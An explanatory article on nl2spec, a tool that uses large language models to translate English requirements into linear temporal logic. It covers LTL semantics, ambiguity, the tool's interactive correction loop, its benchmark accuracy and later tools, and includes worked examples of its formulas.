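# nl2spec: translating natural language into temporal logic with language models

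## Requirements in English and in linear temporal logic

nl2spec is an open-source tool that translates a requirement written in English into a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Matthias Cosler, Christopher Hahn, Daniel Mendoza, Frederik Schmitt and Caroline Trippel, of Stanford University and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, presented it in 2023 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. A large language model does the translating. Along with the formula it returns sub-translations, which pair phrases of the sentence with pieces of the formula, so that a user can correct a piece and run the translation again.

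nl2spec is a tool for formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses software to prove that a program or a hardware design has a given property. Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the system and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do. An English sentence cannot serve as the specification, because a proof requires a statement that is definitely true or definitely false of each thing the system might do. For example, "every user should get a fair turn" does not meet that standard until someone decides what a fair turn is.

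Engineers use specifications for model checking, synthesis and runtime verification. In model checking, a program decides whether the specification holds in every possible run of the modelled system. In synthesis, a program constructs a system that satisfies the specification in every run, if one exists. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) traces both problems to a 1957 paper by the logician Alonzo Church. In runtime verification, a monitor, as Leucker (2013) defines it, reads a finite part of a single run and gives a verdict on it.

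None of these methods compares the specification with what its writer meant, so if the writer has misunderstood the formula, the software will check or build the wrong thing without warning. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, describe writing specifications as slow, error-prone manual work that is usually left to experts. Experts also make mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study of LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

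They then asked people to translate short English sentences into LTL. The answers were wrong 47% of the time both in a class of 57 students and in a later group of 11, and 28% of the time among 29 researchers who had met LTL before. That last figure rests on only two questions per researcher. The same groups did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates of 23%, 24% and 15%. Eighteen of the wrong LTL answers from the class of 57 fitted a reasonable reading of the English that the question-setters had not intended, so some of the errors came from ambiguous English rather than difficulty with LTL.

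### Traces and formulas

An atomic proposition is a basic statement, such as "a request is pending", that is true or false at each step. A trace is an infinite sequence of steps that records which atomic propositions hold at each one. Traces are infinite because the logic was made for systems that are not supposed to stop. When Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic as a tool for verification in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, a program was usually considered correct if it halted with the right output. That definition does not fit an operating system, for which halting is abnormal. Pnueli suggested that such a system is correct if it responds to every request, and he adapted two operators, F and G, from the logic of tense to express this. Vardi (2025) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* that "next" and "until" were added later.

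The modern syntax fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any atomic proposition, ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". From these one can define "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) in the ordinary way. A formula is true or false at a particular step of a trace, and the temporal operators have the following truth conditions, which Jackson (2023), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, sets out for students at the University of Edinburgh:

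- X φ ("next") is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at step i if φ is true at some step j ≥ i. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always", or "globally") is true at step i if φ is true at every step j ≥ i. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

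Several details here confuse people. The present counts as part of the future, so F p is true if p holds now. A p with no temporal operator applies only to step 0, so forgetting the G turns a permanent requirement into one about a single step. Greenman and colleagues found that this was the most common mistake when people translated English into LTL. The formula p U q does not require p to become false when q becomes true, although some of their subjects thought it did.

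What p U q does require is that q happen at some point. English is less strict: "stay behind the line until I call you" is an instruction one can obey perfectly well if the call never comes. LTL has a separate operator for this, weak until, defined as

p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p.

On a trace where p holds at every step and q never does, p W q is true but p U q is false. About half of the larger student class misread U as W, as did two of the researchers.

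### A shared resource

The nl2spec paper illustrates LTL with two processes that share a resource. Let r0 and r1 mean that process 0 or process 1 requests the resource, and g0 and g1 that the system grants it to process 0 or process 1. The specification is

G(r0 → F g0) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G ¬(g0 ∧ g1).

In English, the requirements are that whenever process 0 or process 1 makes a request, that process eventually gets a grant, and that the two never hold grants at the same time.

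| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and every later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | r0, r1 | g0 | g1 | nothing holds |
| Trace B | r0, r1 | g0 | nothing holds | nothing holds |

Trace A satisfies the formula. Both requests are pending at step 0. g0 follows at step 1 and g1 at step 2, so both implications are true at step 0. At every later step r0 and r1 are false, and an implication with a false "if" part is true. No step contains both grants.

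Trace B violates the formula. Process 1 makes its request at step 0 and g1 never holds, so F g1 is false at step 0 and G(r1 → F g1) fails. The other two parts are true on trace B, but the conjunction is true only if all three are.

Someone watching trace B unfold could never be sure of this violation, because the grant might still come at the next step. For such cases, *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives monitors a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false. By contrast, a step with both g0 and g1 would establish a violation immediately.

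The formula also permits a system that ignores its inputs and alternates grants forever (g0, g1, g0, g1, ...), because it doesn't require a request before each grant. An engineer might not expect this. Adding ¬g0 W r0 would forbid a grant to process 0 before its first request. Weak until is the right operator here because ¬g0 U r0 would also require process 0 to make a request eventually, and a process should be free never to make one.

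### Equivalence and parentheses

Two formulas are equivalent if they are true on exactly the same traces, however differently they are written. Since G distributes over "and", for example, the specification above is equivalent to one with a single G in front:

G((r0 → F g0) ∧ (r1 → F g1) ∧ ¬(g0 ∧ g1)).

Anyone who checks a translation therefore has to compare what the formulas mean. A correct formula can look quite unlike the reference answer, and two formulas that differ only in their parentheses can have different meanings.

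A case in point comes from the instructions that nl2spec gives to its language model. They include the sentence "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" with the translation G a -> c U b. Where parentheses are missing, a reader of LTL falls back on an order of precedence, much as a reader of arithmetic does with 2 + 3 × 4. In the usual order, the one in Jackson's slides, the operators that take one argument (X, F, G and ¬) bind most tightly, then U and W, then "and" and "or", and implication last. So the formula reads

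(G a) → (c U b),

which means: if a holds at every step, then c holds until b does. The English sentence calls for something else, namely

G(a → (c U b)),

a requirement that applies afresh at every step where a holds.

The formulas (G a) → (c U b) and G(a → (c U b)) differ on a trace where a holds only at step 0 and b and c never hold. The first is true because G a is false. The second is false because a holds at step 0 but c U b does not, since b never holds. The other worked example in the instructions has the same defect. It translates "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as G r -> F g, which under the usual operator precedence constrains only traces where r holds at every step.

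The order of precedence is a convention, and careful people have used others. In December 2022, Finkbeiner told students at CISPA that the order in the course's lecture notes did not match the popular textbooks (*LTL operator precedence rules*, 2022). He changed the notes, which also changed the meaning of some formulas in that week's exercises. A reader who applies G to the whole implication will find nothing wrong with the two worked examples, but a verification program that follows the textbook order will check the other property. Human writers do not seem to make this mistake very often. Greenman and colleagues attributed only two of the wrong answers in their larger class to missing parentheses alone.

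### Translators before nl2spec

Long before language models, researchers tried to spare engineers some of this work. One approach restricted the English to a fixed grammar, so that a program could mechanically translate each permitted sentence form into its formula.

Another approach was to collect the formulas that people need most. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett motivate theirs with the requirement that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of the doors there. The requirement is easy to follow in English, but its LTL formula has five "until" operators nested one inside another, and few people could write it correctly without practice. Their remedy was a catalogue of common patterns, each with a ready-made formula into which the engineer puts the propositions of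 their own system. In the online version, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the "response" pattern is G(P → F S) and the "absence" pattern is G ¬P, so the shared-resource specification consists of two responses and an absence.

Dwyer et al. collected 555 specifications from papers, colleagues and student projects, and judged that 92% were instances of their patterns. This is good evidence that practical requirements mostly use a small part of what LTL can express, though they did the matching by hand and counted close variants as matches. An engineer with a catalogue of patterns still has to recognise which one a sentence calls for.

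NL2LTL, a software package by Fuggitti and Chakraborti (2023), automates that recognition. It uses either a conventional language-understanding engine or one of OpenAI's language models to choose from a set of templates taken from DECLARE, a specification language for business processes. It returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a confidence score and a translation back into English. The English lets users catch mistakes that the score can hide. In the paper's sample output, for the request "Send me a Slack after receiving a Gmail", the conventional engine's top candidate requires every Slack message to be directly followed by a Gmail message. This reverses the requested order, yet the confidence score is above 0.9999. The package also cannot correctly translate a requirement that fits none of its templates until a developer adds a new one.

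Fine-tuning removes that limit. Researchers take a language model trained on a large body of general text and train it further on pairs of English sentences and LTL formulas, so that it can write any formula instead of only filling in a template. In 2022 Hahn, Schmitt and four co-authors did this with T5, an openly available model. Their training sentences were regular in structure, and Cosler and colleagues say the method has had only initial success on freely written English. They also say that no earlier tool can detect an ambiguity and resolve it with the user. This is slightly overstated, since their own survey includes a 2020 system by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar that built specifications interactively from English and examples.

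nl2spec does without the extra training and relies on few-shot prompting, in which the query to the model contains a description of the task and a few worked examples for it to imitate. One further setting matters for what comes back. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the temperature controls how often the choice departs from the likeliest: near zero the output is almost the same each time, and at higher values it varies more. Cosler and colleagues set it to 0.2 in their experiments, low enough to keep the formulas fairly stable while still letting repeated queries disagree.

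## How nl2spec translates a sentence and lets a user correct it

Cosler and colleagues introduce the tool with a sentence about the shared resource, "Globally, grant 0 and grant 1 do not hold at the same time", with the proviso "until it is allowed". A user types the sentence into a web page and chooses a temperature and a number of runs. nl2spec adds the sentence to the end of a prompt and sends the prompt to a language model. The tool can use different models, and the best results in the paper came from Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on computer code.

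### From the sentence to the formula

The prompt consists of a few lines of instructions, then worked examples, then the user's sentence. The instructions tell the model to produce an LTL formula and a step-by-step explanation, and they list the permitted operators with their meanings in English. Most of the paper's experiments use the minimal prompt, which contains only two worked examples. The researchers deliberately wrote this prompt before they collected their test sentences.

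Both examples have the same layout, which the model imitates in its answer. Each gives the English sentence, a slot labelled "Given translations" for sub-translations the user has already settled, an explanation in English, a dictionary of sub-translations and the final formula. For "Globally if a holds then c is true until b", the dictionary pairs "Globally" with G, "a holds" with a, and "c is true until b" with c U b. A fourth entry covers everything after "Globally". So the phrases can overlap, and a phrase can translate to a bare operator instead of a complete formula.

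The order of the layout matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and all the earlier text affects the next token. When it writes the final formula, that text includes its own explanation and dictionary. Given translations work the same way, making a formula that contains those pieces more likely without forcing the model to use them. No fixed rule joins the pieces together either, a weakness that Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) set out to remove in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*. In the minimal prompt, the slot for given translations is empty in both examples, so the model gets no demonstration of how to use them.

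For the sentence about grants, the tool returned

G((!((g0 & g1)) U a)),

where ! is "not", & is "and", and a stands for "it is allowed". One of the sub-translations pairs "do not hold at the same time" with !(g0 & g1). nl2spec also runs the model's formulas through a standard LTL parser. A parser can catch a missing bracket, but it accepts any well-formed formula, whether or not it is the right one.

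Cosler and colleagues call this translation correct, and it follows the English word for word, but its meaning is odd. The operator U requires a to hold eventually, and the G in front repeats that requirement at every step, so permission has to come infinitely often. A system that never gets permission to grant the resource to both processes, and never does so, violates the formula. Someone writing such a requirement would more likely want weak until. Checking the sub-translation for "do not hold at the same time" would not reveal the problem, because that piece is correct.

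The worked examples lack outer parentheses, as in G a -> c U b, but this may be a printing fault. The printed list of permitted operators has no symbol for "or", although the tool's formulas use one. Another prompt, in the full version of the paper, shows a function f of several signals with no parentheses around the signals. If the typesetting dropped those symbols, it could have dropped parentheses from the worked examples too, so readers can't tell from the printed prompt which formulas the model was given to imitate.

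### Names and other logics

A user can also fill the "Given translations" slot before the first query, for instance to choose names for the atomic propositions. Cosler and colleagues demonstrate this with "Globally, when process 0 terminates, process 1 will start in the next step". They entered t_p0 for "process 0 terminates", and the model then named the other proposition s_p1 to match. Naming a proposition does not ground it, that is, tie it to something observable in the actual system. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which presents a benchmark for such tools, describes nl2spec as requiring the user to supply this grounding with the sentence, as a dictionary that links phrases like "grant 1" to known propositions.

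The prompt is a plain text file, so users can adapt nl2spec to another logic by writing new instructions and examples. Cosler and colleagues did this for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), whose formulas describe measured quantities in continuous time. In STL, G[2,6] means "at every moment from 2 to 6 seconds from now". One of their examples translates "Between 2s and 6s the signal is between -2 and 2" as G[2,6] followed by the condition that the signal's absolute value is below 2. They present the STL prompt as a proof of concept and report no accuracy for it.

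People who write prompts also pass on their own interpretation of English to the model. In a prompt for smart homes, the researchers translate "Lights are only on if somebody is in the room" as an equivalence. That would require the lights to be on whenever the room is occupied, even at night when the occupant is asleep. The English sentence requires only the implication that if the lights are on, somebody is in the room.

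### Votes and the translation loop

nl2spec can send the same prompt several times. Each run produces its own sub-translations, and the confidence score of a sub-translation is the number of votes it gets across the runs. The web page selects the one with the most votes and offers the others in a drop-down menu. The experiments used three runs, so a score rests on very few votes.

The user can now edit a sub-translation, delete it, add a new one or pick an alternative from the menu. Cosler and colleagues write the whole procedure as an algorithm, which amounts to the following:

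1. Build the prompt from the sentence, the worked examples and any given sub-translations.
2. Query the model as many times as the user has chosen, and display the formula, the sub-translations and their scores.
3. If the user approves the formula, stop.
4. Otherwise, let the user change the sub-translations, put them in the "Given translations" slot and go back to step 1.

A translation loop is one round of querying the model and reviewing its output. By default, nl2spec carries the sub-translations with the most votes into the next round, so it is useful to delete a bad one that could mislead the model again. The algorithm stops only when the user approves the formula, and the user's judgement is the only check on it. The model rewrites the whole formula each round, so an edit to one part may change another, and a careful user has to reread everything.

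### "In the next two steps"

Five experts wrote a benchmark of 36 sentences with LTL formulas for the paper, and the researchers used it to test nl2spec. They count at least nine of the sentences as ambiguous, including "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps."

The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires that whenever a holds, b holds at that step or the next. The tool's initial translation, before any human correction, was G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps after a. For example, on a trace where a holds only at step 0, the expert's formula is true and the tool's is false if b also holds only at step 0. If b instead holds only at step 2, the tool's formula is true and the expert's is false.

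Many English speakers would choose neither formula. The sentence could mean that b must hold at both of the next two steps, or at one or the other. The table shows all four readings on traces where a holds only at step 0 and b holds at a single step.

| Reading | b only at step 0 | b only at step 1 | b only at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: G(a → (b ∨ X b)) | true | true | false |
| Tool: G(a → X X b) | false | false | true |
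| Both following steps: G(a → (X b ∧ X X b)) | false | false | false |
| Either following step: G(a → (X b ∨ X X b)) | false | true | true |

The expert counted the present step as the first of the two, which even someone skilled in LTL could not tell from the sentence alone. Someone has to ask the sentence's writer, or the writer has to notice the ambiguity. The researchers, who had the expert's formula, entered b | X b (where | means "or") as the translation of the words after the comma. The tool then produced the intended formula.

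That correction was written in LTL. To type b | X b, a user has to know what X means and that b without X refers to the present step. The model then only had to put G(a → ...) around it. With a formula this short, the user does most of the translation by making the edit, but in a longer one the user could correct a single clause and leave the rest to the model.

The same holds for plain mistakes. The tool translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a & b), which requires both a and b at every step. Cosler and colleagues fixed this by changing the sub-translation of "b holds as well" to the incomplete formula "-> b". To think of that change, a user must already know that the sentence is an implication.

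### Asking the user for something other than LTL

Two of nl2spec's authors, Daniel Mendoza and Caroline Trippel, have since worked on ARTEMIS, a tool that does not ask users to edit formulas. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) argue that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing one. ARTEMIS generates many candidate formulas and shows the user traces that satisfy some candidates but not others. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and ARTEMIS discards the candidates that don't match the answer. The table above could be used the same way, since a user who accepts the trace with b only at step 0 would rule out every reading except the expert's.

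ARTEMIS looks for traces that split the remaining candidates roughly in half, so the number of questions usually grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the evaluation, no requirement needed more than 11 traces. However, a program simulated the user by answering according to an expert's formula, so it never misjudged a trace as a person might. Before seeing any traces, users of ARTEMIS must also confirm that the tool has divided the English requirement sensibly.

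Another approach is to ask the user questions in English. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), built for Signal Temporal Logic, looks for vague or ambiguous wording and asks the user about it. For suspected ambiguities, it generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares them with the original requirement to decide what to ask.

Their main example shows the limits of this. The requirement is that if signal x1 exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x2 will decrease for the next 30 seconds. ClarifySTL asks how much x2 should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers 0.5, and the first time that x1 exceeds 0.2. The tool then produces

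F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5).

The formula misrepresents both answers. G[0,30] covers the 30 seconds from the start of the signal, where the formula is evaluated, not from the moment x1 exceeds 0.2. The formula also turns a decrease of 0.5 into a value below 0.5. The questions were good and the clarified English is much better than the original, but a user who can't read STL couldn't tell that the formula doesn't match it.

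### What agreement between runs reveals

nl2spec's votes are meant to help with ambiguity too. If three runs give different pieces of formula for the same phrase, the phrase deserves a second look. It may be ambiguous, or the model may simply have made a mistake in one of the runs. Mendoza and colleagues define the difference by what experts would accept. A requirement is ambiguous if different experts would find formulas with different meanings plausible, while a formula is erroneous if no expert would find it plausible. By that definition G(a & b) in the earlier example is an error, but votes among a model's own answers cannot establish this.

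The user learns less when the runs agree. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, warn that a model may choose one reading of an ambiguous requirement without flagging the ambiguity, and every run can then return the same formula. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains that repeated sampling should produce the alternative readings when the model recognises the ambiguity and so gives them comparable probabilities. But sampling often produced too little variety in the experiments of *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023), where models translated ambiguous sentences into formal representations. Those models are old, but they date from the same period as nl2spec.

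A low temperature keeps nl2spec's formulas stable, but it makes the problem worse by hiding much of the disagreement that a user would want to see. Setting the temperature to T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the choice between two readings comes down to a single token, and at temperature 1 the model picks the first reading 70% of the time and the second 30%. At nl2spec's setting of 0.2, the odds become 0.7⁵ to 0.3⁵, so the second reading turns up in only about 1.4% of runs. Three runs at that setting would include it about 4% of the time, while five runs at temperature 1 would include both readings 83% of the time.

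Hall and Eiers use five runs at temperature 1 in VERIMED, their tool for medical-device requirements. VERIMED also compares the samples differently. It uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether any state of the device satisfies one sample and violates another. If none does, the two samples count as the same.

VERIMED flagged 12 of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine because their samples differed in meaning. In the paper's example, the samples differ on whether a permitted temperature range includes its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. The language model rewrites each flagged requirement until all its samples have the same meaning, which it managed for all 12. A person then reviews the new text. This review matters because the model may have made the wrong choice about the endpoints, even though the new wording leads to one formula.

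More samples do not always help, because a vote can only select a reading that appears among them. Mendoza and colleagues had a Gemini model generate up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement in five collections, and for about 14% of the requirements none of the candidates was plausible.

### A correction that changed only the notation

VERIMED's equivalence check would have been useful for the other ambiguous sentence that Cosler and colleagues discuss in detail, "a holds until b holds or always a holds". They say its operator precedence is unclear and a human has to decide. In the conference version of the paper, the expert's formula is (a U b) ∨ G a, while nl2spec's is a U (b ∨ G a). After the researchers put parentheses around a U b in the sub-translation, nl2spec produced the expert's formula.

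The two formulas are in fact equivalent:

a U (b ∨ G a) ≡ (a U b) ∨ (a U G a) ≡ (a U b) ∨ G a.

The first step holds because "until" distributes over "or" on its right-hand side. The formula a U (b ∨ G a) is true if b or G a is true at some time step and a is true at every earlier one. If b is true at that time step, then a U b is true. If G a is true there, then a U G a is true. Conversely, if either a U b or a U G a is true, then a U (b ∨ G a) is true.

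For the second step, suppose a U G a is true. Then a holds up to some step and forever from that step on, so G a is true. Conversely, if G a is true now, then a U G a is also true, because "until" can be fulfilled at the present step.

Both formulas therefore express a W b, the weak until defined earlier, so the correction changed the notation but not the meaning. The parentheses would matter if the sentence ended differently. For example, "a holds until b holds or c holds" could mean (a U b) ∨ c or a U (b ∨ c). On a trace where a holds only at step 0, c only at step 1 and b never, the first is false and the second is true. A user who compares the formulas by eye has to work out whether the difference changes the meaning. With a program that checks LTL equivalence, the researchers could have found that this sentence needed no correction.

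## How accurate the translations are

The sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds" comes from the 36-sentence expert benchmark that Cosler and colleagues used to measure nl2spec's accuracy. They asked five experts to supply sentences they expected a neural network to translate badly. Each entry had to be a single sentence with at most five atomic propositions, called a to e. Because the sentences already use these letters, the benchmark tests only the logic and doesn't require working out what each letter stands for in a real system.

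A translation counted as correct only if it had the meaning the expert intended, even for the at least nine sentences that are ambiguous. One of these sentences reads "One of the following aps will hold at all instances: a,b,c", where "aps" means atomic propositions. The expert's formula is G(a ∨ b ∨ c), which requires at least one of them to hold at every instance but allows which one to change. The translation G a ∨ G b ∨ G c, which requires the same one to hold throughout, would count as incorrect.

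### The 2023 results

| System | Correct out of 36 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL | 1 | 3% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 2 | 6% |
| nl2spec with Bloom, initial translation | 5 | 14% |
| nl2spec with GPT-3.5, initial translation | 12 | 33% |
| nl2spec with GPT-3.5, benchmark examples in the prompt | 17 | 47% |
| nl2spec with GPT-3.5, after corrections | 21 | 58% |
| nl2spec with Codex, initial translation | 16 | 44% |
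| nl2spec with Codex, benchmark examples in the prompt | 21 | 58% |
| nl2spec with Codex, after corrections | 31 | 86% |

Bloom is an openly available model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). NL2LTL did badly because most of the sentences didn't fit any of its templates.

The accuracy figures are very uncertain because the test used so few sentences. The 95% confidence interval for Codex's accuracy is about 30% to 60% for its initial translations and about 71% to 94% for the corrected ones. Chance could explain the four-sentence gap between Codex and GPT-3.5, but not the wider gap between Codex and the two older systems.

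The count may also contain a small error. Cosler and colleagues present the translation of "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as one that needed correcting, although nl2spec's first formula was equivalent to the expert's. If they scored that formula as a failure, Codex's initial total should be 17.

For the rows with benchmark examples, the researchers drew four of the 36 sentences at random, put them in the prompt with their answers, and left them in the test. Three of the four had not been solved before. If Codex copied the four answers, its score on the other 32 rose only from 15 to 17.

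The 86% figure is the most likely to mislead, because Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and already had the experts' formulas. Codex got 20 of the 36 sentences wrong at first, and they fixed 15 of those in at most three translation loops each, 1.86 on average. The paper's "user study" was the collection of the 36 sentences. The result therefore shows that someone who knows the right formula can usually steer nl2spec to it, but it doesn't show how often an independent user would succeed. Corrections were also less effective with GPT-3.5, where they fixed only 9 of 24 failures.

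Codex had correctly translated 11 sentences that Bloom had not. In an experiment without human help, the researchers gave Bloom Codex's sub-translations for these sentences, and Bloom then translated 4 of them correctly. The researchers conclude that better sub-translations lead to better formulas. This is plausible, but a sub-translation can cover most of a sentence, so Bloom may have had little left to do except copy.

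### Sentences with doubtful answers

Even after three attempts at correction, nl2spec failed to translate five sentences correctly. Cosler and colleagues list them with their reference formulas in an appendix to the full version of the paper. Some copies of this list have missing or garbled symbols, so a mismatch between a sentence and its formula may be a copying error rather than a mistake by the expert.

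"Once a happened, b won't happen again" has a sensible reference, G(a → X G ¬b). The one for "a releases b" is odd. "Release" is a standard LTL operator: b must hold up to and including the first step where a holds, or forever if a never does. In symbols this is

(b U (a ∧ b)) ∨ G b.

The reference formula has ¬a where the standard formula has a. On a trace where b holds only at step 0 and a never holds, the reference formula is true because b ∧ ¬a is true at step 0. The standard formula is false because b stops holding without a ever having held.

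Two other sentences, "not a holds at most two timestamps" and "a must always hold, but if is execeeds, it allow two timestamps to recover", share the reference formula ¬G ¬(a ∧ X a). This simplifies to F(a ∧ X a), which means that at some point a holds twice in a row. A trace satisfies this formula if a holds at steps 0 and 1 and is false forever after. Both sentences seem to mean something closer to G(a ∨ X a ∨ X X a), which requires that a is never false for more than two steps in a row.

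The last of the five, "a holds in every fifth step", cannot be expressed in LTL using only a. LTL cannot count in fives, so no such formula can require a at steps 0, 5, 10 and so on while leaving the other steps free. The expert instead wrote a formula that also requires a to be false in between, which the sentence doesn't mention.

Doubtful answers also appear outside these five. In the prompt with benchmark examples, "a can only happen if b happend before" becomes ¬a U b, which requires b to happen eventually. The English doesn't require this, so weak until would fit it better. Another benchmark sentence, "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand", has a more careful reference, F b → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)), which requires a only if b happens. Under strict scoring, a translator can therefore lose a point for a formula that fits the English better than the expert's does.

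### A smaller model on the same sentences

In *LTLGUARD* (March 2026), Andresel, Mateis and colleagues reported a new test on the 36 sentences. They wanted a translator that a company could run on its own computers to keep confidential requirements in-house. Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B, has 14 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Bloom's. LTLGuard finds translated examples of similar sentences and adds them to the prompt, blocks tokens that would break the grammar of LTL, and returns any remaining parser errors to the model.

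Of the 137 examples in the store, 15 had the same structure as sentences in the benchmark, so the researchers ran the test with and without them. They also scored the test twice, once by the strict rule and once accepting any reading they found plausible.

| LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| With the overlapping examples | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Without them | 50.0% | 63.9% |

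The strict score of 50.0% is the fair comparison with Codex's 44%, a difference of two sentences. Still, a much smaller model had matched the best initial result of 2023. The lenient score adds five of the 18 strict failures, which the researchers themselves judged to be reasonable readings that differed from the expert's. They also could not understand the sentence about recovering in "two timestamps", even with the reference formula.

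The overlapping examples helped partly by passing on the experts' interpretations. For "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the reference is G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which applies whenever at least one of a and b is false. Without the overlap, LTLGuard produced G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which applies only when both are false and is arguably the more natural reading. It matched the reference when its store contained a near-copy of the sentence. When the researchers changed the formula stored with that example, the output changed too. A company could use this to make a translator follow its own conventions, but it also means that a higher benchmark score does not necessarily reflect a better grasp of LTL.

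### Longer specifications

The benchmark's sentences average 10 words, with a maximum of 21. Their formulas average 10 symbols (operators and propositions), with a maximum of 37. Hardware specifications are much longer. In 2024 three of nl2spec's authors, Mendoza and colleagues, tried to translate the English specifications of three modules of an Arm bus, the part of a chip that carries data between components. Those specifications average 449 words, and their formulas average 434 symbols.

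Their tool, SynthTL, arranges sub-translations in a tree. For instance, it translates "read transaction is in progress and HREADY is high" as C ∧ D, where C and D are placeholders for the two halves. Each half gets its own node and formula, and SynthTL keeps splitting until the pieces are simple. A program then substitutes the formulas into one another. nl2spec leaves this last step to the language model, which may get it wrong even when every sub-translation is correct.

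The user approves or corrects each node without having to read the whole formula. SynthTL then uses a model checker to test whether the formula holds on the hardware design. If it doesn't, either the translation or the design is wrong, and the tool identifies the nodes that could have caused the failure. The experiments used an earlier hand-written formalisation in place of the design.

For comparison, the researchers built an idealised nl2spec that started with correct sub-translations, so the model only had to combine them. If three tries failed, it received larger correct pieces and tried again, until the only piece left was the full answer. The researchers ran this on the three modules with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it failed all six times.

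SynthTL produced a correct formula in all six cases, but this was almost guaranteed, because the person playing the user supplied the correct formula for a node whenever none of the model's suggestions was right. On average, that person supplied the formulas for 37.5% of the nodes in the final tree. The comparison is therefore good evidence about combining pieces but only weak evidence about translating them.

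Length alone explains much of nl2spec's failure. If a model gets each of 50 parts right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 50 right only 36% of the time. An engineer can avoid some of these failures by translating one requirement at a time.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use newer models and larger tests, and their scores range from under 30% to over 90%. The highest scores come from VLTL-Bench, the benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*. It consists of sentence patterns made from the 36 expert pairs and seven new ones, filled in with actions from warehouse, traffic-light, and search-and-rescue settings.

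The lowest accuracy figures come from two studies. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, tested seven general-purpose models on 447 sentences from logic textbooks and the material of Greenman and colleagues. They later tested Claude 4.5 on 56 security requirements. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained their own translator on more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices.

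In the table, a translation is correct if it is equivalent to the reference formula, except in the row with grounding.

| Study | Model | Test | Atomic propositions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* | nl2spec with GPT-4.1-mini | VLTL-Bench | marked in the sentence | 88–92% |
| The same | The same, with separate grounding | VLTL-Bench | model must find and ground them | 30–35% |
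| Danso and colleagues | seven models, GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 447 sentences | supplied | 24% on average, 72% at best |
| The same | Claude 4.5 | 56 security requirements | supplied | 38–59%, depending on the prompt |
| The same | Claude 4.5 | the same 56 | model must find them | 40–47% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | their own | unseen requirements from 13 fields | definitions supplied | 28% |

Grounding accounts for the largest drop. In the first row, the model receives sentences with placeholders such as prop_1 in place of the actions. One of these sentences, derived from the one about a, b and c, requires at least one of three placeholders to hold at each step. In the second row, the model has to match phrases to actions, such as "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" to search(wine_glass). The best method tested grounded every proposition correctly in 13% of the warehouse sentences.

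The second row's reported accuracy for the warehouse, 29.6%, seems too high given that 13%, because a formula with a wrongly grounded proposition should not count as correct. The row's three scores are identical to the paper's results for the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on two sample traces. A wrong formula can pass that test, so the true end-to-end accuracy is probably lower.

The 88–92% is not directly comparable with Codex's 44% either, even though most of the patterns come from the same sentences. With GPT-3.5, nl2spec scored 33% on the original benchmark and 46–51% on VLTL-Bench, which suggests that VLTL-Bench is easier, probably partly because its makers had GPT-4o flag nonsensical sentences and removed them. A fine-tuned T5 model scored 100% in all three settings, but with only 43 patterns, a model can do that by recognising which one it has been given.

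Accuracy also depends on how the model is asked for the formula. Danso and colleagues' 24% average covers strong and weak models and several kinds of prompt, and fewer than half of the outputs were well-formed. The best result, 72%, came from a Claude model that built its formulas as Python objects, a format that prevents many malformed outputs. Greenman and colleagues tested researchers, who did equally well, though they were scored differently.

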